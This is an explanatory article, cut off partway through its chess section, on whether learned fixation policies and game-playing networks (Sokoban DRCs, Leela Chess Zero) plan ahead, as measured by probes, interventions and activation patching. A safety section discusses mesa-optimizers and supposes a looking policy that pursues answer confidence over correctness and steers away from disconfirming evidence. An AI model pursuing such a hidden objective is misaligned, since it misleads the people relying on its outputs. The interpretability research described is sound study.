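# How to tell whether a learned attention or perception component looks ahead

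## Systems that choose where to look, and what planning would mean in them

In active perception, a system chooses its next observation. A robot arm that can't see the handle of a cup may move its camera around the cup before grasping it. A program with a huge photograph and little computing power may process a few small regions at high resolution and skip the rest. Most computer vision programs instead interpret whatever image they are given.

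Roboticists have worked on active perception for decades. *Revisiting Active Perception* (2016) describes an active perceiver as one that knows why it wishes to sense, and on that basis chooses what to perceive and how, when and where to do it. *Active Visual Perception* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) requires the system to select an action partly for its expected effect on later visual evidence. This excludes a robot that collects new images only because it is driving along a route, and a model that reasons at length over one fixed image.

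Both definitions require looking ahead at least one step, but neither specifies how far. A system could choose each look only for what that look will reveal, or it could choose a look because of the later looks it makes possible. The two are hard to tell apart when a neural network has learned the rule for looking from examples.

### The glimpse loop

A fixation is the location at which a system aims a look, and a glimpse is the partial view that it gets from that look. Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *FoAViS*, built a system that views a still image through four glimpses, the first always at the centre. Each glimpse sets off the same steps:

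1. Sample the glimpse. The system reads 4,096 points of the image, dense around the fixation and sparse towards the periphery, much as a human retina does.
2. Encode it. A convolutional network, a common type of network for images, turns the points into features: numbers that describe what is there.
3. Update the memory state, the activations in which the network accumulates information across glimpses. (Activations are the numbers that a network computes between input and output.) In this system the memory state is a 64 × 64 grid laid over the image, with 128 numbers in every cell.
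4. Give a task answer, such as the name of the object or a label for every pixel.
5. Choose the next fixation. A small network called the policy head reads the memory state and scores every cell of the grid. The system converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next fixation from them.

The scores in step 5 form a priority map, which says how worthwhile each location is as the next place to look. The learned rule that leads from past glimpses to the next fixation is the fixation policy. With $F_t$ for the features of glimpse $t$, $H_t$ for the memory state after it and $f_{t+1}$ for the next fixation, the loop comes down to two lines:

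$$H_t = \mathrm{LSTM}(H_{t-1}, F_t), \qquad f_{t+1} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid H_t).$$

The LSTM is a standard recurrent unit with learned gates that control how much old content it keeps and how much new content it adds. The policy is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ represents the network's adjustable weights.

*Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) introduced this design as the Recurrent Attention Model, or RAM. Earlier programs had worked through scenes region by region, but Hassler and colleagues credit RAM with the first systematic deep-learning framework for doing so. Later systems still have the same components. RAM was meant to reduce computation. A convolutional network does more work the more pixels an image has, whereas RAM's designers can set its workload independently of image size. Its glimpse is a stack of square patches around the fixation,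 each twice as wide as the one before, all scaled to the same size. Its memory state is a single list of numbers with no spatial layout.

With six glimpses, RAM misclassified 1.29% of small images of handwritten digits, compared with 42.85% for a network given one glimpse at a random location. Six glimpses also cover much more of a digit than one does, so the gap overstates the benefit of choosing locations. FoAViS offers a cleaner comparison because both models took four glimpses. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it classified 68.5% of images correctly when its own policy chose the last three glimpses. A matching model trained and tested with random locations reached 63.7%.

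So the learned policy finds better places to look, but this isn't evidence of planning, because a policy that always chose the single most useful next look would also score well. Li and colleagues warn that success at a task alone can't even show that choosing observations helped.

### How a fixation policy learns

Training a neural network normally means nudging every weight in the direction that lowers the error. The choice of a location gets in the way. The system draws one place out of many, and the error gives no smooth signal about the places it didn't draw. Mnih and colleagues therefore used policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The system runs on many images and draws fixations from its own current policy. Training then raises the probability of looks that came before a better result than expected, and lowers the probability of looks that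 came before a worse one:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\!\left(f^{\,i}_{t+1} \mid H^{\,i}_t\right)\left(R^{\,i}_t - b^{\,i}_t\right).$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $M$ is the number of runs, and $R_t$ is the reward training credits to the look chosen at step $t$. The baseline $b_t$ is typically the reward expected at that point. Subtracting it makes the estimate less noisy without changing the average direction of the update.

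Designers decide how much of the future goes into $R_t$, and they do it with the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose look A brings a reward of 0.1 and sets up a next look worth 0.5, while look B brings 0.2 and sets up a next look worth 0.1. Training favours B at $\gamma = 0$, by 0.2 to 0.1, and A at $\gamma = 1$, by 0.6 to 0.3, with the switch at $\gamma = 0.25$.

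RAM and FoAViS are at opposite ends of this scale. In RAM's classification tasks, the only reward is a 1 at the end of the run for a right answer, and every look in the run shares the credit. In FoAViS, Hassler and colleagues reward each look for the drop in task loss it produces, $r_t = L_t - L_{t+1}$, where the loss $L$ is low when the system puts high probability on the right answer. They set $\gamma$ to zero, so a look gets no credit for what it makes possible later.

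Raising the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1 turns a reward for immediate improvement into a reward for the end result. At $\gamma = 1$, the successive drops in loss add up to $L_t - L_T$, where $T$ is the last glimpse. $L_t is already fixed when the system chooses where to look, so the choice can affect the total only through the final loss $L_T$.

### Choosing looks under uncertainty

Mnih and colleagues describe choosing where to look as a partially observable Markov decision process, a sequence of decisions in which the system receives only partial observations of the true state of the world. In theory, the system should base these decisions on the belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states of the scene given the observations so far.

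Take a picture with a single digit, a 3 or an 8, in one of its four corners, and a small arrow in the middle that points to the right corner. There are eight possible scenes, and before the first look each has probability 1/8. A look at the top left corner that finds blank paper rules out two of them and leaves the other six at 1/6 each. Bayes' rule gives the general form of the update. For a still image, fixation $f$ and result $z$ turn the belief $b$ into

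$$b^{f,z}(s) = \frac{\Pr(z \mid s, f)\, b(s)}{\Pr(z \mid f, b)}$$

for every possible scene $s$. If the scene can change between looks, the system must also allow for the change before it applies the rule.

Write $U(b)$ for the uncertainty that remains under belief $b$, measured as entropy in bits (one bit for a fair coin toss). The expected gain from a look at $f$ is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty afterwards:

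$$g(b,f) = U(b) - \sum_z \Pr(z \mid f,b)\, U\!\left(b^{f,z}\right).$$

A myopic policy, also known as a greedy one, chooses each look for its immediate gain only:

$$f_{\text{myopic}} = \arg\max_f\; g(b,f).$$

A non-myopic policy takes account of the looks that follow. With $n$ looks left, the ideal one chooses

$$f_{\text{non-myopic}} = \arg\max_f \Big[\, g(b,f) + \gamma \sum_z \Pr(z \mid f,b)\, V_{n-1}\!\left(b^{f,z}\right) \Big],$$

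where $V_n(b)$ is the largest value that the bracket can take and $V_0 = 0$. This is a Bellman equation, the same recursion that Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception*, use for networks of cameras, with information gain as the reward and the discount factor written out. When only one look remains, or when $\gamma$ is zero, the second term vanishes and the two policies coincide.

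The myopic and non-myopic policies behave differently on the arrow picture. Suppose the system gets two looks and $U$ measures only the uncertainty about the digit, which starts at one bit. Looking at the arrow reveals nothing about the digit, so its immediate gain is zero. Looking at a random corner finds the digit one time in four, so it gains 0.25 bits on average. The myopic policy therefore looks at a corner, and after a second corner its expected total gain is 0.5 bits. The non-myopic policy looks at the arrow, then at the corner with the digit, and gains the full bit.

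The result depends on what $U$ counts. If the system is also rewarded for knowing where the digit is, three bits are uncertain at the start. Looking at the arrow resolves two of them, while looking at a corner resolves about 1.06, so the myopic policy picks the arrow too. A look that seems far-sighted may be greedy for some other quantity, so we can't infer foresight from behaviour without knowing the system's reward.

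The picture is also contrived. Satsangi and colleagues say that a myopic choice is typically sufficient when the scene is static, and that reasoning further ahead can be better when it changes. Exact lookahead takes a lot of computation in either case. FoAViS has 4,096 candidate fixations, which make nearly 17 million ordered pairs of looks, not counting the different things each look might reveal.

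A trained network need not carry out any of these sums. Its memory state summarises past glimpses, as a belief state would, but it need not encode a probability distribution. Suppose engineers trained a RAM-like system on a million arrow pictures with $\gamma = 1$. It might well learn to look at the arrow first, but it could do so by habit, because training had rewarded that first look, without representing the next one internally. Its policy would then be non-myopic even though it involved no planning.

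### Lookahead, planning and search

Lookahead is the internal use of information about future states or actions to choose the present action. A network may contain a forecast, meaning an internal representation of a future state, but this is not lookahead if it doesn't influence any choice.

Planning asks for more than lookahead. In reinforcement learning the usual definition requires an explicit world model, a component that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. MuZero, a game-playing program that searches through the predictions of such a model, plans in this sense by construction. RAM and FoAViS have no such component, and under the usual definition the question of whether they plan would hardly arise. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, faced the same difficulty with a network that plays Sokoban,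 a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They dropped the demand for an explicit model and kept three conditions, which carry over to looking as follows:

- The agent forms plans. A fixation policy would have to represent possible sequences of later fixations before it makes them.
- It evaluates the plans by predicting their consequences. Some internal process would have to favour a sequence because of what those looks are likely to reveal, and drop or revise a poor one.
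- The plans influence what it does. A different plan would have to lead, at least sometimes, to a different next fixation.

A habit fails the first condition, and a forecast that goes unused fails the third. The second is probably the hardest to establish, since a network might store a route learned in training and follow it without evaluating it. Bush and colleagues report that their Sokoban network meets all three. They specify that they mean planning at the moment of decision, not "background planning", in which an agent consults a world model during training to improve its policy. A similar distinction applies to the discount factor, which weights future rewards during training and has no role afterwards.

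Search is planning that compares several alternative sequences. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) makes the same distinction. Its experiments concern lookahead along a single line of play and leave open whether the network compares several lines.

In a game like Sokoban, the player sees the whole board and knows what each push will do, so its plan can be a fixed path. But someone planning to look at the arrow doesn't yet know which corner to look at next. A plan for looking therefore has to branch on what each glimpse shows or follow the most likely course, and either may be harder to recognise in a network's activations than a path across a board.

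### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given quantity from a network's activations. Probes are usually linear, which means they multiply the activations $g$ by a learned vector $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$ and pick the answer with the highest score $w_k^\top g$. Researchers keep probes this simple so that a success reflects what the network has already computed rather than computation done by the probe. Bush and colleagues used probes with as few as 160 parameters, and they trained baseline probes on the raw picture of the board to measure how much could be predicted without the network. For a fixation policy, researchers could train a probe to read the fixation after next from the memory state. If it beat a baseline probe trained on the raw glimpses, the memory state would hold information about a future look in an easily readable form. This result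 would not show whether the policy uses that information.

An intervention deliberately changes a network's activations to see how its behaviour changes. A probe's learned vectors suggest which change to make. Bush and colleagues add the vector for the answer they want to the activations, $g' = g + w_k$, and let the network continue. If the activations at that place steer the agent, it should then act as though it had formed the plan that vector represents. The control is to add vectors of similar size from an untrained probe, because almost any large enough disturbance will change what a network does. To test whether a fixation policy plans, an experiment would alter the activations that encode a later look and check whether the next look changes as the altered plan requires.

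### Why the question matters for safety

Engineers who build a component to select image regions test whether it selects useful ones, but they don't usually test whether it plans, so planning could go unnoticed as long as accuracy stayed high. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the general argument for concern. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, which its input-output behaviour doesn't settle. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because its designer optimized it for that purpose, but doesn't itself optimize for anything.

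Training can produce a network that is itself an optimizer, which "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a mesa-optimizer. Such a network may run a powerful optimization process that its programmers never intended, and it may optimize for something other than the objective they trained it on. A fixation policy, for example, might learn to plan looks that make its answer more confident, when its designers wanted the answer to be correct. The two goals mostly agree on familiar images, but on unfamiliar ones the planner might steer away from evidence that would overturn its first guess.

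That case is hypothetical. Hubinger and colleagues argue from theory, cite no instance from perception, and wrote in 2019 that systems at the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. Their definition is stricter than the three conditions for planning because it requires a search among alternatives and an explicitly represented objective. A network could form, evaluate and follow a single plan without either, so evidence that it plans its looks would not be enough to show that it is a mesa-optimizer. They add that the term refers to a network that implements an optimization process, not to a smaller agent inside it. This bears on a separate dispute over whether planning can be attributed to one part of a perception system.

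### Four views of the evidence

Views differ on what would show that a fixation policy plans. On one view, planning is a process inside the network, so only probes and interventions can establish it. On another, behaviour is enough: if a system's first look changes with the number of looks remaining, the system is taking the later looks into account. A more sceptical view is that choosing one look at a time is enough for good performance, so there is little reason to expect a plan. Some findings that seem to favour planning also have a simpler explanation, in which the network's representations of the future are forecasts that help it interpret its next input and play no part in choosing where it looks.

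## The view that internals decide: plans found in networks that play Sokoban

The main reason to demand evidence from inside the network is that a habit and a plan can produce the same behaviour. A policy trained on the arrow pictures could look at the arrow first out of habit or as part of a plan, and more arrow pictures won't show which. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) imagined a network that has learned from examples to imitate a planning program almost perfectly. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude such a network, and chose to judge systems by their behaviour instead.

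Someone who holds that internals decide would say we can't classify the imitator yet. It may have learned the program's procedure or a huge stock of good responses, and the difference could show up on the first puzzle unlike the training examples. Finding an internal plan would also let engineers read what the system is going to do before it acts. They could test their reading by altering the plan and checking whether the behaviour changes to match.

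The most detailed evidence of this kind comes from networks that play Sokoban. The player can push boxes but never pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these experiments are small, with an 8 × 8 playable area, four boxes and four targets.

### A general-purpose network with time to think

Guez and colleagues, at DeepMind, wanted to know whether a network without any built-in planning machinery could learn to plan. Their design is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory is a grid, and it updates each cell of the grid from that cell and its neighbours. The version that most later work examines stacks three such layers and runs the whole stack three times before every move. Each run is a "tick". With $i_t$ for the encoded picture of the board, $s_t$ for the hidden state after move $t$'s computation and $f_\theta$ for one pass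 through the stack,

$$s_t = f_\theta\big(f_\theta(f_\theta(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t\big).$$

The hidden state has the same layout as the board. In the agent that Bush and colleagues later studied, each layer's cell state (the LSTM's longer-lasting memory) holds 32 numbers for every square. A small final network converts the hidden state into a probability for each possible move.

The DRC learned from reward alone. It got 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and it lost 1 for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Researchers call this "model-free" training because the network is given no simulator of the game or search routine. After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of new levels from the standard set, while an agent built to simulate future moves solved 84%.

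Guez and colleagues then tested whether the network could use extra computing time, as a planner should. They replaced up to ten of a trained network's opening moves with actions that do nothing, so the board stayed the same while the network continued to compute. Performance on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. An LSTM without the grid-shaped memory showed no such gain.

This result is consistent with planning, but any computation that settles gradually will do better when it runs for longer. Because a ConvLSTM passes information mainly between neighbouring squares, a few extra ticks might just help it take in the whole board. Bush and colleagues also raised the possibility that the DRC's behaviour comes from complex learned heuristics. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, compared the thinking time that levels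 required with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examines to solve them. They found no correlation, so if the DRC was searching, it was searching differently from A*.

### What the activations predict

Bush and colleagues designed a procedure with a step for each of their three conditions on planning:

1. Choose concepts that a planner could use, and train linear probes to find out whether the network represents them.
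2. Decode those concepts repeatedly as the network computes, and look for signs that it builds, evaluates and revises plans.
3. Alter the decoded plan and see whether the agent's behaviour changes accordingly.

The researchers chose two concepts that describe the future of a single square. One is the direction in which the agent will next enter the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers can label every moment correctly only once the episode has ended and they know what the agent did next. A successful probe therefore predicts the agent's future behaviour.

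The smallest probes, called "1x1", received only the 32 numbers stored in one layer at the square they were predicting. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. Since the agent never visits most squares again, a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting "never". They therefore scored the probes by macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each value and weights all five values equally.

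The probes on activations scored far higher than baseline probes on the raw observation. Widening the window to 3x3 helped the baseline a lot but barely helped the probes on activations, which suggests that the network stores information about each square's future at the matching position in its memory. The baseline is easy to beat, though, because a 1x1 window on the raw observation shows only what is on that square, such as a wall or a box, while the activations there already include information from the rest of the board. Beating it shows that the network has computed useful information about the future, but the network might not use that information.

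### Watching a plan take shape

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows tended to form paths from particular boxes to particular targets. The paths grew over the first few ticks of an episode, some forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several could grow during the same tick. The researchers compared this to bidirectional search, in which a program searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet.

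To measure the improvement, the researchers held the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 additional ticks, and applied the probes after each tick. The decoded plans predicted the agent's later behaviour better as the ticks passed. The plan therefore improves during the same extra thinking time that helps the agent solve more levels.

A set of handmade levels links the two more closely. In each, the agent starts beside a box that it could immediately push onto a target. That target lies in the mouth of a corridor with another box and target at the far end, so the push blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues varied the corridor's length and counted the thinking steps that the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels. It needed none for corridors of length 2 and three for corridors of length 14. The decoded arrows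 suggest why longer corridors took more steps. In the longest ones, the arrows spread backward from the far end, and the plan for the first box changed once they reached the entrance.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mostly from examples. In some, the decoded plan first sends a box along a short route that can't work, then switches to a longer one that can. In others, the plan sends two boxes to the same target, then reassigns one. The researchers also changed levels during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed to go around it in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in three of five. The researchers suspect that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching for better ones.

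### Changing the plan

For the intervention tests, Bush and colleagues built levels that each have a short route and a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short one. In one set of levels the routes are for the agent, and in the other they are for a box. Each set has 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

The intervention had two parts. At every step, the researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the cell state at each square of the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route, until the agent or the box had set off along it. A trial counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated everything with vectors of similar size from untrained probes. The average success rates over five sets of vectors were:

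| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent's route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors rerouted the agent about 30% of the time, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points across sets. This isn't so surprising in a level with only two routes, where any disturbance that puts the agent off the short route leaves only the other one. The box results in layer 3 are harder to dismiss, because random vectors almost never worked there and trained ones usually did.

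In both tests, the direction vector marks the start of the long route, so the intervention partly dictates the next move. Bush and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment on 200 levels with the blocked-corridor trap, none of which the agent could solve without thinking time. In one version of the intervention, they added only one kind of vector, at the corridor entrance, to represent the agent stepping into the corridor later. This was highly successful at layer 2, with the agent moving the first box out of the way and solving the level. The vector contains no instruction about that box, so changing a later step of the plan led the agent to take the earlier action that step required.

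The researchers also tried the reverse, adding a vector for pushing the first box aside. This worked no better than random vectors at layer 2, but much better than the corridor vector at layer 3. They infer that the network detects conflicts between parts of its plan at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, and updates the boxes' routes at layer 3.

Their last piece of evidence comes from training. They saved a copy of the agent every million moves for the first 50 million, then measured how well probes could decode the two concepts in each copy and how many more of 1,000 medium levels that copy solved when it had five thinking steps. The two measures rose together, and early copies with poorly formed plan representations got no reliable benefit from extra time. We would expect this correlation if the plans produce the benefit, but many abilities improve early in training, so it is weaker evidence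 than the interventions.

### Harder levels and deliberate delays

The levels with two ready-made routes are easy to interpret but unlike the ones that make Sokoban difficult. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on the hardest levels in the standard collection. They trained their own DRC and changed its activations just enough for the probe's output to match a chosen direction. Then they checked whether the agent's next move was in that direction.

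The researchers' probe for box directions could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Changing the network activations it read changed the move in 49.3% of cases, or in 82.5% counting success in any alternative direction that didn't obviously trap the box. The same intervention with the probe for the agent's own direction worked much less often, in 7.1% and 20.7% of cases.

Several differences between the experiments probably account for most of the gap between these last figures and the success rates above 90% for the agent's route. Bush and colleagues edited every square of the short route throughout an episode, in levels where the other route also led to a solution. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, often in positions where a wrong move would have serious consequences. They suggest that the rest of the network's memory still held the original plan and conflicted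 with the edit. When they stopped intervening, the network usually went back to a better plan.

Another, deeper reason may be that the solution to a Sokoban level is largely a sequence of box pushes, and the agent's walk between pushes follows from it. The decoded plans for boxes contained fewer mistakes than those for the agent, so Bush and colleagues suspect that the network works out the box routes first and fills in the agent's movements where needed. Anyone testing another system may likewise find that its plan concerns the effects of actions more than the actions themselves.

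Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward. Most of the circles begin within the first five steps of a level, when a hasty push can do the most damage, and the plans decoded at those moments are worse than usual. On the hard levels, the plan's F1 score was 51% at the start of a circle, compared with 68% at matched moments elsewhere. It then improved by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 for the comparison steps.

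If the agent circles to gain time, standing still should work just as well. The researchers found that six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the early circles. They also made the agent stand still when it was about to start a circle, for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed, for 30 steps or more, the path it would have taken after the circle. The network had apparently learned in training to delay when its plan wasn't ready, which helps explain why forced delays improve its results.

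### How the network builds a path

A probe can show that a plan exists without showing how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) directly inspected the hidden state of the DRC trained for the 2024 study. The state has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel is a grid of numbers over the board. They found that 59 of the channels hold parts of a path. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that a box there will go right.

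The researchers checked these labels by erasing what selected channels carried over from one move to the next, while leaving the network able to recompute those channels from the picture of the board. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, they also tested random sets of 37 path channels, which reduced the share by 41.3%.

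The path grows through the network's convolutional kernels, the small grids of weights that determine how each square affects its neighbours. A simplified version of the process for one row of squares is

$$p_x^{\text{new}} \approx a\,p_{x-1} + b\,p_{x+1} + e_x,$$

where $p_x$ is the value of a "push right" channel at column $x$, and $a$ and $b$ are positive weights. The term $e_x$ carries information about the board: it is positive near boxes and targets and negative at obstacles. The real network has separate kernels for the two directions, as well as the LSTM's gates.

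The term with $a$ extends the path forward. A push to the right from column $x-1$ brings the box to column $x$, where it may need another push to the right. The term with $b$ extends the path backward from the target. If the plan needs a push from column $x+1$, a push from column $x$ can bring the box there. Other kernels connect channels for different directions, which lets a path turn. Their weights are smaller, so the path tends to continue straight until something stops it.

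The same kernels also remove dead ends. When a path growing forward from a box runs into an obstacle, the obstacle produces a negative value at the end of the path, and the backward kernel carries that value towards the box, square by square. This cancels the last few moves and lets an alternative emerge. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this process as a form of backtracking.

When two routes are open, the channels for different directions suppress each other at the square where the routes split. In one example, a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared at the first tick, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers set the connecting kernels to zero, both routes stayed active. Some channels don't compete in this way because they store moves for much later. They are necessary when two boxes must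 cross the same square in different directions at different times.

Reading the channels directly also improved the interventions. Changing the agent-movement channels altered the next action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. Changing the box-movement channels did so in 86.3%, slightly above the probe's 82.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes gave weight both to channels that drove the plan and to channels that only correlated with it. An intervention through a probe may therefore have a weak effect because the probe found the wrong direction in the activations, so a weak effect doesn't by itself show that the network has no plan.

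### Does the network search?

The DRC clearly forms plans and acts on them, but it is less certain whether it compares alternatives in the way that search requires. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not generate several plans and select the one with the highest predicted value. They had tried to find such values with a probe and failed.

The 2025 study of the mechanism makes this look less clear-cut. Two candidate routes can be active at once, and the strength of their activations determines which one the agent takes. Targets strengthen a path and obstacles weaken it, so the activations behave a little like estimates of value. But they don't measure a path's length, even though the training reward penalises every step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this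 to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

They also call the network a mesa-optimizer and present it as an answer to the question of whether such agents exist. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a search through possibilities and an explicitly represented objective. The competition between routes plausibly counts as a search, at least on a small scale. The objective is harder to locate, because the tendency to connect boxes to targets lies partly in the activations and partly in fixed weights.

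### Other networks, another game and a rediscovery by AI agents

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of kernels and the same competition between routes in four other DRCs that they trained independently. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in DRCs with one tick and with nine, and in a ResNet, a common convolutional network that keeps no memory between moves and so would have to form its plan again at each move. The 2024 study also reports a causal plan representation in a ResNet, although only one of the study's main findings held there.

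The evidence from another game, Mini PacMan, is weaker. In this game, a player gathers food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Bush and colleagues call their Mini PacMan results preliminary. The results come from probes, so they don't show whether the agent uses the information. The researchers say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

In a follow-up from October 2026, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether the network forms internal plans. The agents, built on several commercial language models, had no internet access and didn't receive the findings of the 2025 study. The researchers had divided those findings into 11 parts, and the agents recovered an average of 8.33 over three runs. The agents did best on probing, had more trouble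 with interventions, and missed the bidirectional planning.

This is some reassurance that other investigators, given the same question, would find similar evidence, but it isn't an independent replication. Stephen Chung is an author of both papers, a language model did the scoring (with a blinded expert check), and the original study may have been in the models' training data. Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI is an author of all three human studies, so they aren't fully independent of each other either.

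The procedure depends on a good first guess about what to probe for. Du and Chung report that the weaker AI systems in the comparison often chose unsuitable targets early on, which hampered everything that followed. Bush and colleagues picked their concepts by hand, guided by the fact that a Sokoban plan can naturally be described square by square. Had their probes failed, it would have been hard to tell whether the network had no plans or had plans in another form. Inspecting every channel, as the 2025 study did, relies less on that guess, but 21 of the 96 channels still have no label.

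Plans may also be easier to find in Sokoban than in a task about looking. The boxes and targets are obvious places to start a path, and the DRC's memory is laid out like the board, so researchers knew where to look for each part of a plan. FoAViS's grid-shaped memory might allow something similar, but RAM's memory has no such layout.

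## Lookahead found in a chess network, and cases where it is overruled

The Sokoban networks run several ticks before every move, so a plan can develop over those ticks. The network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero instead passes each position through its 15 layers only once. It then outputs a probability for every legal move, so any lookahead has to happen within that single pass.

Leela's developers built it to win at chess, not to study planning. In competition, a separate search program uses the network to explore possible sequences of moves. To study what the network does by itself, researchers remove the search program. The network still plays well without it. A bot that used only a similar network reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs.

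The network, Leela, is a transformer, like today's language models. A language model keeps a separate list of activations for each piece of text, and Leela keeps one for each of the 64 squares. The squares exchange information through attention heads, 24 in every layer. For each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information one square receives from the other. At the output, a move's score depends only on the activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands (its target square). In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Erik Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about future moves on the squares those moves involve, so they knew where to start looking.

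### How the filter shapes the results

The experiments use Lichess puzzles, in which only one line of play wins. In one, white moves a knight to g6, black must take it with a pawn, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept those that met three conditions:

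- A much smaller network gave no more than 10% probability to any of the moves the player had to find.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply was fairly obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. These are positions where lookahead should help and where Leela succeeds, so we can't use them to estimate how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. The filter also favours sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there, in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. Most of the effects below are weaker in the other 17%.

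The third condition matters most for comparing chess with looking. Because of it, the chess experiments test lookahead where the future is unusually easy to predict, so a plan hardly needs to branch, whereas a plan for looking might need to.

### Corrupting the square of a future move

The first line of evidence comes from activation patching, an intervention that replaces some of a network's activations with activations from a different input:

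1. Run the network on the puzzle.
2. Run it on a corrupted version, with one piece moved or one pawn added or removed.
3. Run it on the original puzzle again, but at one square in one layer, insert the activations from the corrupted run.
4. Measure how much less the network now favours the correct move.

If $p$ is the normal probability of the correct move and $p'$ its probability after patching, the measure is the drop in log odds:

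$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p'}{1-p'}.$$

The choice of corruption determines what the test can detect. Jenner and colleagues wanted changes that only a careful player would notice, so they picked ones that made Leela stop choosing the correct move but hardly affected the small network.

In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the first move's target and the corrupted square, averaged only 0.55, which would take 50% to about 37%. The square of the opponent's reply was much less important than the third move's target, perhaps because the reply is so obvious.

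Patching alone does not rule out a simpler explanation. In the example, h4 might matter because the network marks it as a dangerous square for black's king, without representing a rook move there two turns later. The other two lines of evidence make this explanation less likely.

### Heads that connect later moves to earlier ones

When the researchers patched one attention head at a time, the 12th head of layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. It often moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square, where the network uses it to choose the first move. Setting the one weight for that connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

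This is a striking result for one of roughly 1.5 million attention weights, but it depends on the type of puzzle. When the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, removing the other 4,095 weights had a larger effect than removing that one.

Jenner and colleagues also found 78 heads whose attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. They suspected these heads help work out what a piece could do after a future move. To test this, they blocked information leaving the third move's target square through the heads for that type of piece, except to the square the piece came from. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking heads for other types of piece had little effect. Of the three lines of evidence, this comes closest to showing that the network evaluates a future move by its consequences.

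### Reading the third move

The third line of evidence is a probe. It has the same form as the calculation inside an attention head, and it scores pairs of squares. Given the first move's target square $t_1$, it estimates the probability that the third move will land on square $y$:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\big(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\big).$$

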